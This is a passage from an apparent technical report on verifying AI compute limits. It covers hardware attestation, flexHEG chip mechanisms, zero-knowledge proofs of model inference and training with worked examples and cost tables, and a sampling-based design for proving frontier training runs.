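Here h is the function that produces the large number, and the system keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed 2,048-bit prime. The order of the factors does not affect the product. Each factor depends on the record's position in the dataset, so PAL\*M would detect an owner who returned record 7 when the program requested record 3. If the program reads a record twice, the record contributes two factors, which changes the result.

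Training GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, took 425 minutes with this method and 401 minutes without it, an overhead of 5.6% of the total time. When the dataset fitted into protected memory, the overhead was 0.014%. For fine-tuning models with four to eight billion parameters, it was at most 2.3%. The overhead was again much higher for attesting to a single answer, at 45% to 66% of the total time, but it was at most about 11% for a session of 50 questions.

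Hashing would not be a serious obstacle for larger runs. It took about 2.4 milliseconds per record of 1,024 tokens. Ten trillion tokens make almost ten billion such records, which one processor core would hash in about nine months. With 2,048 cores, one for each AI chip, hashing would take a little over three hours.

Chantasantitam and colleagues left attestation for training across many machines to future work. The hashes from different machines can be multiplied together, but a verifier also has to account for the chance that someone may have compromised a few of the machines.

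Neither system reports how many operations a run took, though both could. A measurer could count the parameters (N) and training tokens (D), calculate 6 × N × D and report only whether the result is below 10^25 FLOP. It would also have to record the starting weights, because a company could otherwise train a model for 9 × 10^24 FLOP, load the result into a new run and declare only the second run. The starting weights should be either freshly generated random numbers or the output of an earlier run with its own attestation.

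### When the prover owns the machine

The hospital's main worry is the cloud company's software and staff. The company has physical access to the machine, but it has many customers and would ruin its business if it were caught attacking one of them. By contrast, a company or state that has to prove compliance with a compute limit may own the machine, keep it for years and have a strong reason to make it sign something false.

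Designers of confidential computing exclude many attacks that such an owner could attempt from their security claims. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker may read and alter the traffic between CPU and AI chip, replace firmware or remove the chip. They exclude more sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging to probe the connections inside. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude all physical attacks. They checked their protocol formally with a program called Tamarin, but the protocol's guarantees hold only under the same assumptions.

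If an owner extracted a chip's signing key, the owner could sign any measurements. The certificates, random number and expected values would all look correct. Nvidia could revoke the certificate, but only after someone discovered the theft.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that hardware evidence can still be useful, depending on who is cheating. Commercial companies would mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware, which signed firmware makes harder to exploit. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack some chips physically. States have laboratories that can alter or read individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be extremely laborious. Ansari considers a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture the more serious danger from states, since it would affect every chip at once.

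He therefore proposes that hardware should make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with seals. If an owner has tampered with 5% of its chips, an inspector who examines 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip, provided the inspector can recognise the tampering. This works only if the bundle ties each report to a particular chip in a particular server. Otherwise, the owner could use one stolen key to answer for thousands of chips.

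### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's paper rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms for governing compute, drawing on published research. Among the possible sources for a bundle, he considers cloud billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection deployable now, and chip registries and software-based location checks feasible in the near term. On-chip operation counters, attestation of whole training workloads and proofs of training still require research and development, and they include the methods that an international treaty would need most.

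His rating for workload attestation rests partly on the view that confidential computing doesn't yet support several AI chips at once. Asad and Grunseid's results on eight B200s have made that view outdated. Physical attacks by the owner are still a good reason for caution.

Of the three ways Ansari distinguishes to count operations on a chip, he thinks the H100's existing performance counters would protect least against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia built them for debugging and they are accessible through firmware. Another design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which disables part of it when an approved allowance runs out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari suspects that protecting such small circuits against physical attack would require more space.

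The third approach is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it for ARIA, a British government research agency, and describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A small additional processor would sit with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor the instructions and data going in and out. It could count operations, record hashes of the training data and sign the results. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and might permanently disable the chip.

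"Flexible" means that governments could agree on new rules later and load them onto the same hardware. The guarantee processor could, for example, stop a run at an agreed limit, or work only while it has a current licence. Its designers recommend open-source security components so that rival states can inspect them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the system into new chips and retrofitting it to existing ones.

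*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that FlexHEGs are still a concept. Nobody has published how much they would slow an AI chip by checking everything that enters and leaves it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. They also concede that governments may see fully automatic enforcement inside their own chips as a violation of sovereignty. A device that only counts and reports would probably meet less resistance than one that can switch a chip off.

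Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If full-scale development began now, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. He worries that chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries by then, which would make it harder to require the mechanisms in every advanced chip.

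### A sample bundle

A bundle for the next few years would have to do without trustworthy operation counters. In this invented example, an AI company called Northfield rents chips from a data center called Harbour:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Northfield trained the model N-7 with less than 10^25 FLOP, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens and including work repeated after restarts |
| Period and place | 1 March to 7 April 2027, Harbour's site in Rotterdam |
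| Chips | 2,048 B200s in 256 servers, with a list of chip and server identifiers and their certificates |
| Location | Signed answers to timed challenges from three servers |
| Customer | Harbour's statement that only Northfield used these servers, with Northfield's ownership records |
| Chip-hours | 1,867,776 (2,048 chips for 912 hours) |
| Software | Hash of the virtual-machine image, with CPU and AI-chip reports from the start, the end and 20 random times, each answering a new challenge |
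| Commitments | Hashes of the code, training data, starting weights and final weights |
| Measured result | Random starting weights, 16-bit arithmetic, total below 10^25 FLOP |
| Signatures | Northfield, Harbour, and the attestation keys of the CPUs and AI chips |

The verifier starts with the chip-hours. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the most these chips could have done is

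1,867,776 × 3,600 × (2.25 × 10^15) ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the limit, so the rental record alone doesn't prove the claim. With 16-bit numbers, Northfield would have had to keep the chips at 66% of their peak speed for all 38 days to exceed 10^25, well above the usual 40%. With 8-bit numbers, 33% would have been enough. The claim therefore depends heavily on the measured program's report that the run used 16-bit numbers and stayed below the limit.

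N-7 might have 100 billion parameters and train on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The verifier would learn none of these numbers. It would have to trust Nvidia, Intel and whoever reviewed the measuring program, unless a zero-knowledge proof replaced that part of the evidence.

A smaller run would need a much simpler bundle. If Northfield had used fewer than about 617,000 chip-hours, it could not have reached 10^25 FLOP even with 8-bit arithmetic at full speed. The chip-hour limit would be lower for 4-bit arithmetic. For a run below the limit, the verifier could accept the claim based on the chip identities and rental records, without evidence about the software.

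The hash of the final weights remains useful after the run. If Northfield trains N-7 further on other chips and offers the new version to the public, the new weights will not match the committed hash. An attestation that links the model's answers to its weights would expose the change. The bundle will not reveal a new version that Northfield keeps for internal use on chips it never declared.

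## How zero-knowledge proofs of AI computation work and what they cost

A zero-knowledge proof could replace much of the trust in chip makers and software reviewers that the sample bundle required. The verifier would check the computation itself by arithmetic, but the prover would have to do a lot of extra computing.

A zero-knowledge proof system needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. (Completeness of declaration, which means that the prover has declared all its chips, is a separate matter.) Soundness means that a prover who makes a false statement will almost certainly fail, whatever it tries. Its chance of success might be one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. A proof has this property if someone without the secret data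 could fake a record of the whole exchange that nobody could tell from a real one, for instance by choosing the verifier's questions in advance. Because the fake can be made without the secret, the real record can't give the secret away.

Anthropic's FlashProve, an open-source prototype released in November 2026, proves that a particular language model produced a particular answer. Its developers proved all three properties in Lean, a system for computer-checked mathematics, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The theorems cover the protocol, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

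### Turning a model into equations

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a prime, as hours do on a clock. If the prime is 101, then 60 + 70 = 29, because 130 is 29 more than 101. Mathematicians call this number system a finite field. Calculations in it involve no rounding, and you can divide by any number except zero.

The prover first turns the model's weights into whole numbers, for example by multiplying each by 65,536 and rounding. It then writes every step of the computation as an equation. An artificial neuron with two inputs gives three:

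a = w₁ × x₁
b = w₂ × x₂
y = a + b

The prover must convince the verifier that it knows values for all these variables that satisfy every equation. The full list of values, including intermediate ones such as a and b, is called the witness. The prime must be larger than any sum in the computation, or the wrapping would change the result. Real systems use primes between 31 and about 256 bits long (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

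### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, and checking a product is much cheaper than calculating it. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where a semicolon separates the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4]
B = [5 6; 7 8]
C = [19 22; 43 50]

The verifier picks two random numbers, r = (10, 3), and multiplies both sides by them:

B × r = (5×10 + 6×3, 7×10 + 8×3) = (68, 94)
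A × (68, 94) = (256, 580)
C × r = (19×10 + 22×3, 43×10 + 50×3) = (256, 580)

Modulo the prime 101, both results are (54, 75), so the claim passes. If the prover had put 51 in place of 50, C × r would have been (256, 583), which is (54, 78) modulo 101, and the check would have failed. The check would miss this error only if the second random number were 0, a 1 in 101 chance. Any wrong matrix has at most a 1 in 101 chance of passing. With a prime near 2^61, that chance is below one in 10^18.

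The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described this check in the 1970s. It saves no work on a matrix this small, where the product takes 8 multiplications and the check takes 12. But for matrices with n rows and n columns, the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications and the check takes 3n². If n is 4,096, the product takes 69 billion multiplications and the check takes 50 million, almost 1,400 times fewer.

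The prover must not know the random numbers in advance. If it knew that r would be (10, 3), it could change the first row of C from (19, 22) to (22, 12). The new row would be wrong, but 22×10 + 12×3 is still 256.

### Commitment

The prover commits to its matrices before the verifier picks the random numbers. Proof systems use commitments that the prover can open at one point without revealing the rest of the data. A single hash of the whole model would also fix the data, but the prover would have to reveal everything to show that any one number was correct.

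One kind of commitment is a Merkle tree. The prover hashes each piece of data, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. To open one piece out of a billion, the prover reveals that piece and about 30 hashes, from which the verifier can recompute the final hash. Before building the tree, the prover encodes the data so that changing a single number alters a large part of the encoded version, which a few random checks will detect.

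Other systems, including zkLLM and VeriLoRA, both measured below, use elliptic-curve commitments, which a large quantum computer could break. Anthropic says FlashProve's hash-based design resists such attacks (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

The verifier doesn't have to be online to choose the random numbers. In the widely used Fiat–Shamir method, the prover calculates them by hashing its own commitment. If the prover then changes a matrix to suit the numbers, the hash changes and so do the numbers.

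### Sumcheck

The verifier still can't carry out the matrix check because it can't see the matrices. But each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, and a protocol called sumcheck lets the verifier confirm a long sum without going through every term.

Suppose the prover has committed to the hidden numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. It writes them as the values of one formula, with x and y each equal to 0 or 1:

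g(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

The formula also has values for other x and y, and the protocol makes use of these:

1. The prover adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1, which gives 8 + x, and sends this. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 8 + 9 = 17, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 8 + 5 = 13. It sends g(5, y) = −2 + 17y, and the verifier confirms that −2 + 15 = 13.
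3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, and calculates −2 + 17×4 = 66. The prover opens its commitment to show that g(5, 4) really is 66.

A prover who claimed 18 would have to send a line other than 8 + x in the first step. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random x almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to prove. The same thing happens in each later step until the opening exposes the false claim.

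Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the verifier does a few calculations, but the prover has to go through all the remaining terms. To cover a whole network, many systems chain these checks, starting from the output and turning each claim about one layer into a claim about the layer before it, until they reach the committed weights and inputs.

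### Lookup

Some functions in a language model, such as exponentials and square roots, take many additions and multiplications to express. The parties can instead agree on a table of every permitted input with its correct output. For 16-bit inputs, the table has 65,536 rows. The prover then shows that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

A common method turns every pair into a single number, and the verifier picks a random number c. The prover has to show that

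sum over pairs used of 1 ÷ (c − pair) = sum over table rows of times used ÷ (c − row)

If the prover used a pair that isn't in the table, the left side has a term that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides differ for almost every c. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can confirm them. The computation required grows with the size of the table and the number of lookups.

### The step that adds secrecy

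Sumcheck and lookup do not hide the data. In the example, the verifier learned from the message 8 + x that the first two hidden numbers add up to 8. With enough such messages, a verifier could learn a lot about a model's weights.

The prover keeps its data secret by masking its messages with random numbers. Before the sumcheck starts, it commits to a second formula, h, with random coefficients, and states h's total. The verifier picks a random number c, and the two run the protocol on g + c × h. The messages look random to anyone who doesn't know h, but the verifier still catches a false claim about g. The prover also has to mix random values into its commitments and mask the numbers it opens at the end.

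A proof system can be sound and produce very short proofs without masking its messages. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that people in the cryptocurrency world often call such proofs "ZK" just because they are compact. A company that wants to protect its weights should therefore ask how the system masks its messages. Even a masked proof does not hide the training algorithm, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), because the algorithm is part of what the verifier checks.

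### Four claims that a proof can support

People speak of "proving AI computation" for several quite different claims:

| Claim | What the prover has to show | Relevance to a compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| One output | A committed model produced this answer | Identifies the model in use |
| One training step | The weights changed as the declared method requires | Accounts for one step |
| A property of a finished model | For example, that it reaches a stated score | None: a small or a large run could have produced it |
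| The total compute of a run | Every step from the starting weights to the final ones, and their combined operations | This is the claim that a limit needs |

Most recent progress concerns proofs of single outputs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents these proofs mainly as a way for customers to check that a provider hasn't secretly substituted another model. It also suggests that they could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, since a regulator could confirm that certain chips were being used to answer questions and not to train a new model.

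Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a model's size and design but chooses weights that reduce it to a much smaller computation. The proof is still valid because the provider did apply the committed weights. But the provider could run the smaller computation to get the same answers and use the spare chip time for something else. A regulator who relies on proofs to account for chip time would also have to check that the model can't be reduced in this way.

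To support a claim about total compute, a prover could show in moments that 6 × N × D is below 10^25 for a committed number of parameters (N) and tokens (D). Proving that a run of that size produced the model takes much more computation. The prover has to link the training steps by showing that each one starts with the weights the previous one produced. Xia and colleagues cite a system called VFT, which can combine the proofs of individual fine-tuning steps into a single certificate for a run. None of the systems they review has proved the full training of a large language model.

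### Reported costs

The costs below are the developers' own figures for different tasks on different hardware, so a lower number doesn't mean a better system.

| System | What it proves | Model | Hardware | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | One A100 (40 GB) | 803 seconds |
| Attestable's prover (2026) | A model's output | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One H100 | 53 tokens per second |
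| FlashProve (2026) | Requests of up to 1,024 tokens | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active per token | One H100 and 24 CPU cores | About 110 tokens per second |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | One A100 (80 GB) | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | One A100 (40 GB) | 41 to 131 seconds |

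zkLLM showed in 2024 that a proof for a fairly large language model was possible at all, at just under 15 minutes per pass. Xia and colleagues ran a version of its public code on a model with 7 billion parameters. One layer took 47.8 seconds, which would make about 25 minutes for all 32 layers, almost twice the published time for the larger model. They used a slower version of the chip and a rewritten program, so this isn't an exact replication. They also found that their version still accepted a proof after they had altered the weights, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim. A verifier who relied on it would have had no assurance about which model had run.

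FlashProve handles over 40 times as many tokens per second as zkLLM, although the work per token is similar because Llama 4 Maverick uses only 17 billion parameters for each token. Part of the speedup comes from the H100, which is about three times as fast as the A100. Much of the rest comes from proving 24 requests together; Razzaq reports only 17 tokens per second for one request at a time. Proving can also use the chip more efficiently than ordinary generation, because the answer already exists and the prover can work on all its tokens at once.

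Proving an answer with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it. The prover must also spend 39 minutes committing to the weights, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof of a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a CPU takes about 17 seconds to check it. Running the model normally on that many tokens takes about an eighth of a second of one H100's time. A verifier with the weights and suitable chips could therefore check an answer faster by repeating the computation, so FlashProve is useful to a verifier who has neither.

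Attestable's figure is harder to assess. It comes from the company's own blog, where the company calls the benchmarks "alpha results". According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the test used a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, the most the prover supports, while Gemma 4 can handle 256,000. The prover rounds all matrix multiplications to 8-bit whole numbers. As of August, Attestable had not named its proof system or published anything that would let outsiders repeat the test. FlashProve's results make such a speed plausible but don't confirm Attestable's figure.

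VeriLoRA is closer to what a compute limit needs because it proves training steps. It covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Its developers say that proving a step takes about a thousand times the resources of running it. Xia and colleagues measured higher ratios on a model with 7 billion parameters, from 5,000 for short inputs to 11,100 for inputs of 2,048 tokens.

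The higher ratios are probably misleading. The longest proof took 253 seconds, close to the developers' own times. At a ratio of 11,100, the ordinary step would have taken 23 milliseconds. But just running 2,048 tokens through a model of that size takes about 2.9 × 10^13 operations, which would take an A100 over 90 milliseconds even at its full 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second. The ordinary step therefore seems to have covered only part of the model. If the proof covered the whole model, the real ratio is probably nearer to a thousand.

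Older proofs of training handled much smaller models. A system called Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image-recognition network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (2026). Another, zkDL, proved a step in under a second, but for a network with 10 million parameters.

zkLLMPoT avoids proving the steps at all. An auditor chooses some text, and the prover shows that the finished, committed model reaches a stated score on it. This takes the same time whether training lasted a day or a year, and checking takes under half a second. It is a good way to prove that a model performs as advertised. For the same reason, though, the proof contains no information about how much compute the training used.

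### Why proving takes so long

AI chips are fast because they have special circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Proofs need exact results on much longer numbers, so a chip has to split one multiplication of 256-bit numbers into many smaller ones. Most provers run on the chip's ordinary integer circuits and leave the fast ones unused. Newer systems use shorter numbers or adapt the fast circuits to proofs, which could recover some of the lost speed.

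The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, which an ordinary run can discard after use. Xia and colleagues cite a figure of 2.9 terabytes for one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters, about 200 times the 14 gigabytes that the weights take up in 16-bit numbers. The prover stays within the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip by handling one layer at a time. Committing to the data is also slow. In one test, a high-end CPU took 463 seconds to commit to a list of about 270 million field numbers and prove it.

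A GPU can run out of memory for a proof before moving data slows the proof much. In tests by Xia and colleagues, moving data took at most 8% of the proving time, but proving a LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model needed at least 45 gigabytes of memory at the longest input. That proof did not fit on a 40-gigabyte A100 and took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

No single improvement would remove most of the proving time, because the slowest part depends on the system and the length of the input. One project made sumcheck almost eight times as fast, but the whole proof ran at most 1.64 times as fast because the commitments were then the slowest part. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM's code that should have sped it up, but the proving time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

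Full training is harder to prove than the LoRA steps that VeriLoRA handles. In LoRA, the prover can commit to the original weights once and reuse the commitment. In full training, all the weights change at every step, so the prover would need a new commitment each time. If each commitment took 39 minutes, as it does for FlashProve's model, the commitments for a million-step run would take 74 years on one machine, or about 13 days on 2,048 machines, which is expensive but possible. Proving the steps themselves would take far more computation.

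Rounding causes a further difficulty. Developers train models with floating-point numbers, but the provers that Xia and colleagues measured start by converting the model to whole or fixed-point numbers. The resulting differences may hardly matter for a single answer, but they build up over a million training steps, and the converted run would end with different weights from the real one. Either the developer would have to train in a format that suits the proof, or the proof would have to reproduce floating-point rounding exactly. Whether models train well in proof-friendly formats is still an open question.

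### The cost of proving a whole training run

Without a proof of full training to measure, any estimate of its cost has to borrow the overhead from a smaller task. For a training run with $100 million of computing, the thousandfold overhead that VeriLoRA's developers report gives

$100 million × 1,000 = $100 billion

FlashProve's overhead is much lower, so the result depends heavily on which figure applies. The last column shows how many B200 chips Northfield, the company in the sample bundle, would need to prove its run on 2,048 B200s in the same 38 days:

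| Overhead | Where it comes from | Proving a $100 million run | B200s needed by Northfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 times | FlashProve, for answers from a fixed model | $7.2 billion | 147,000 |
| 1,000 times | VeriLoRA's developers, for fine-tuning steps | $100 billion | 2 million |

The top row is too optimistic for training, because FlashProve works with weights that never change and a model already rounded to 4-bit numbers. The bottom row is closer to a measurement of training, but it comes from LoRA on models of at most 13 billion parameters. Two million B200s equal about 4.7 million H100s, nearly as much compute as Google owned at the end of 2025, and Northfield's run is small by frontier standards. A complete proof of a frontier run at a thousandfold overhead is therefore far from feasible.

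*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification based on security features in chips, devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers, though many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Proofs are improving quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes real-time proofs of inference for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. For training, a thousandfold overhead would have to halve about ten times before the proof took no more computation than the run. A prover could reach that level sooner by proving only a random sample of the steps, but the guarantee would be weaker.

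## A design for proving a frontier training run

Proving every step of a frontier training run would take far more computation than the run itself. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose proving only random samples of the run. They estimate that this would slow training by 2 to 10%, and that a proof of concept could be ready to deploy in about three years. They measured some of the slowdown on a small model, but most of their figures are estimates, and nobody has built the system yet.

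They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, but argue that the estimate applies only to older methods that prove the whole computation. In their design, AI chips train the model almost as usual while the prover publishes fingerprints of the work. Afterwards, the verifier picks a few parts of the work at random, and the prover has to prove that those parts were done correctly.

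The design covers pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. The model must be dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole network, and the run must take place in a single data center. The cost estimates are for a run like Llama 3.1's, with 405 billion parameters and a $100 million budget.

### The private specification and the public commitment

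Before training, the prover writes a specification of one complete training step. It lists every layer and its dimensions, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, the way data is divided into batches and the random seeds. The verifier never sees the specification. The prover publishes only a hash that combines three things:

commitment = H(H(specification), root(dataset), root(starting weights))

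Here H is a hash function, and each root is the final hash of a Merkle tree, so the prover can later open a single record or weight.

A public program does the checking, taking the specification as a private input. It works for any model described in the agreed format, so the verifier has to examine only this program instead of each company's training code. Developers write that code in tools such as PyTorch, and someone still has to build a converter that turns it into the specification. A faulty converter would make an honest prover fail the check but would not help a dishonest one pass.

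### Making training repeatable

To answer a challenge, the prover has to repeat a step and get exactly the same numbers, down to the last bit. AI chips normally don't manage this, because they round after every addition, so the result depends on the order. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000
1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010

In the first line, each 4 is too small to change the rounded total, but in the second, the two together are large enough. A chip's many processing units finish in a slightly different order each time, so the same training step gives slightly different results. The differences rarely matter to the developer, but even a tiny one changes a hash completely.

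The remedy is to add the numbers in a fixed order, which makes some units wait for others. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the delay on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, using eight H100s. Training slowed by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Most of the delay came from the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other, during the step that calculates how to adjust the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, so the 8.2% figure is the best guide to a similar run.

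For larger models, developers often split one matrix multiplication among the chips in a server, which then have to add up their partial results. The settings in Nvidia's communication software that fixed the order of addition cut bandwidth for large messages by 64% or 89%. The 64% loss could make each training step take 6 to 10% longer, though the chips may be able to avoid much of that delay by calculating while they wait. The paper proposes special software to avoid the bandwidth loss, but nobody has tested it in a full training run.

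### Fingerprints of the work

At every step, the chips calculate Merkle roots for six intermediate results in each layer. Llama's 126 layers need 756 roots, which cover about 35 gigabytes of numbers for a batch of 2,048 tokens. The prover publishes the roots and chains the steps together by hashing each step's record with the previous one, so it can't later insert, remove or change a step without changing everything after it.

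All these records come from the prover, which could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened while its chips did something else. The verifier therefore needs independent evidence. A large training run spreads over thousands of servers that constantly exchange data, so the design places network taps on the links between them. Each tap copies and hashes the passing traffic. The hashes enter the same chain as the prover's roots, and a later challenge can compare the two.

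In the stronger version, the verifier installs the taps as separate devices. In the weaker one, programmable network cards in the servers do the hashing and sign the results. The weaker version is easier to deploy, but the verifier has to trust the card's manufacturer and software. Neither version captures the traffic between chips inside one server. This gap is less serious than it seems for a compute limit, because a server with eight H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take about 100 years to perform 10^25 operations. A hidden run of that size would have to use many servers, which would normally need to communicate with each other.

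Hashing the traffic fast enough is difficult. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests on a link carrying 400 gigabits per second, a common speed in AI data centers. A server with a 32-core processor kept up when the packets were at least 1,500 bytes long. Nvidia's BlueField-3, the kind of network card the weaker version needs, reached only about 162 gigabits per second.

The fastest hashes in these tests also use a secret key and are meant to resist only people who don't know it, but the prover might know it here. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues choose SHA-256, a common hash function that needs no key but takes more computing. They put the BlueField-3's SHA-256 speed at about 80 gigabits per second.

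Using a separate server to tap each link would be impractical at scale. A cluster of 16,384 H100s typically has one 400-gigabit link per chip, so it would need 16,384 tapping servers, eight for every training server. A practical tap would have to be a small dedicated device, probably built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. Both sides would also need to be able to inspect the device, and designing one is still an open problem.

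### Answering a random challenge

The prover must not know in advance which parts of the run the verifier will check, or it could cheat everywhere else. Before training starts, the verifier picks a random seed and publishes a commitment to it, so that it can't change the seed later. After the run, the verifier signs the last link of the chain, which stops the prover from changing its records, and then reveals the seed. A fixed rule turns the seed into a list of steps, layers and individual numbers to check.

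Suppose the list includes one number that a matrix multiplication in layer 40 produced at step 61,204:

1. The prover loads the weights from that step and repeats the calculation on ordinary AI chips.
2. It gives the resulting numbers to a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which runs a program and proves that it ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. Here the program is the public checker.
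3. The checker confirms that the numbers belong to the roots that the prover published during training.
4. It recalculates the chosen number from its inputs, one multiplication and addition at a time.
5. If that number also travelled between servers, the checker confirms that it appears in the right place in the traffic the tap hashed.
6. The verifier receives a proof that all these checks succeeded.

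The zkVM never trains the model. It only checks numbers that the chips have already calculated, and this saves most of the work.

The zkVM checks the chips' real floating-point arithmetic rather than a whole-number version. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and uses about 90 equations to check that the chips multiplied, added and rounded correctly.

This precision rules out the random-number shortcut for checking a matrix product. The shortcut adds the numbers in a different order, so rounding would make the two sides differ even when the product was right. The checker has to recalculate entries one by one, and can afford to do so only for a sample. One of Llama's matrix multiplications produces 2,048 × 16,384 entries for a batch of 2,048 tokens, and each entry takes 16,384 multiplications:

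all 33.6 million entries: 33.6 million × 16,384 × 90 ≈ 5 × 10^13 equations
a sample of 4,605 entries: 4,605 × 16,384 × 90 ≈ 6.8 × 10^9 equations

Sampling reduces the computation needed for this check by a factor of about 7,300. Checking samples from all the layers in a step would take about 2.6 × 10^13 equations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 1,024 AI chips to prove these in seven hours for about $14,000. But Meta used up to 16 million tokens per step for Llama 3.1, or about 8,000 batches of the size assumed here. The $14,000 "full-step" proof would apparently cover only one of those batches.

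The prover also has to keep enough data to repeat any step the verifier picks. One copy of Llama's weights takes 810 gigabytes. The cost estimate includes storage for the last 100 steps, which is 81 terabytes, but after the run the verifier could challenge any step. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps of the paper's example would take 81 petabytes.

Alternatively, the prover could save the weights and the optimizer state (the running averages that training uses to adjust the weights) every 100 steps and recalculate the steps in between. An average challenge would then require repeating about 50 steps, so 20 challenges would take about 1% of the run's total compute. A third option is to check the run in short stretches, each with its own secret seed, and let the prover delete the data for a stretch once it has answered the challenges for it.

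### Three kinds of proof

The genesis proof comes at the start. The verifier picks random records from the committed dataset. The prover trains on them for one step from the committed starting weights, then proves that it used those records and followed the specification. Because the verifier chooses the records after the commitment, the prover can't prepare the result in advance. The proof shows that the declared procedure runs on the prover's chips, but it doesn't show how much training will follow.

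The prover answers the random challenges with in-training step proofs. The verifier can request them during or after the run and choose how much each one covers, from a single operation to a full step. Neighbouring proofs fit together because each layer's committed output must match the next layer's committed input, and each step must start with the weights that the previous step produced.

The third kind, the ex-ante attestation, turns these checks into a limit. Before training, the prover commits to a claim about the run, such as a maximum number of operations, the absence of a certain kind of training, or a maximum share of data that a public classifier may flag. For a compute limit, each step proof carries a running total:

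F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

F(t) is the total after step t, F_step(t) is the number of operations in that step according to the specification, and F_max is the declared maximum. The total starts at zero. The prover can't produce a valid proof for a step that would take the total above F_max.

Northfield, the invented company from the sample bundle, might train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens per step. Each step would then take

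F_step = 6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP

After a million steps the total would be 6 × 10^24, below a limit of 10^25. Northfield could continue through step 1,666,666, but the next step would exceed the limit.

Updating the total takes almost no compute, since it requires only one addition and one comparison. But the current design proves only the sampled steps, so it doesn't show that every addition between them was correct. The paper lists a proof that links every step as a later upgrade. Until then, the verifier can multiply the operations per step by the number of steps, which the taps can help count.

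### What sampling can miss

If a prover has altered a fraction f of the entries in a result, a randomly chosen entry is correct with probability 1 − f. The chance that k random checks all miss the alteration is therefore

(1 − f)^k

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend 4,605 checks, which detect widespread changes almost certainly but often miss rare ones:

| Share of entries altered | Chance that 4,605 checks miss it | Checks needed for a chance of 10^-20 |
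|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10^-20 | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | about 1% | about 46,000 |
| 0.01% | about 63% | about 460,000 |

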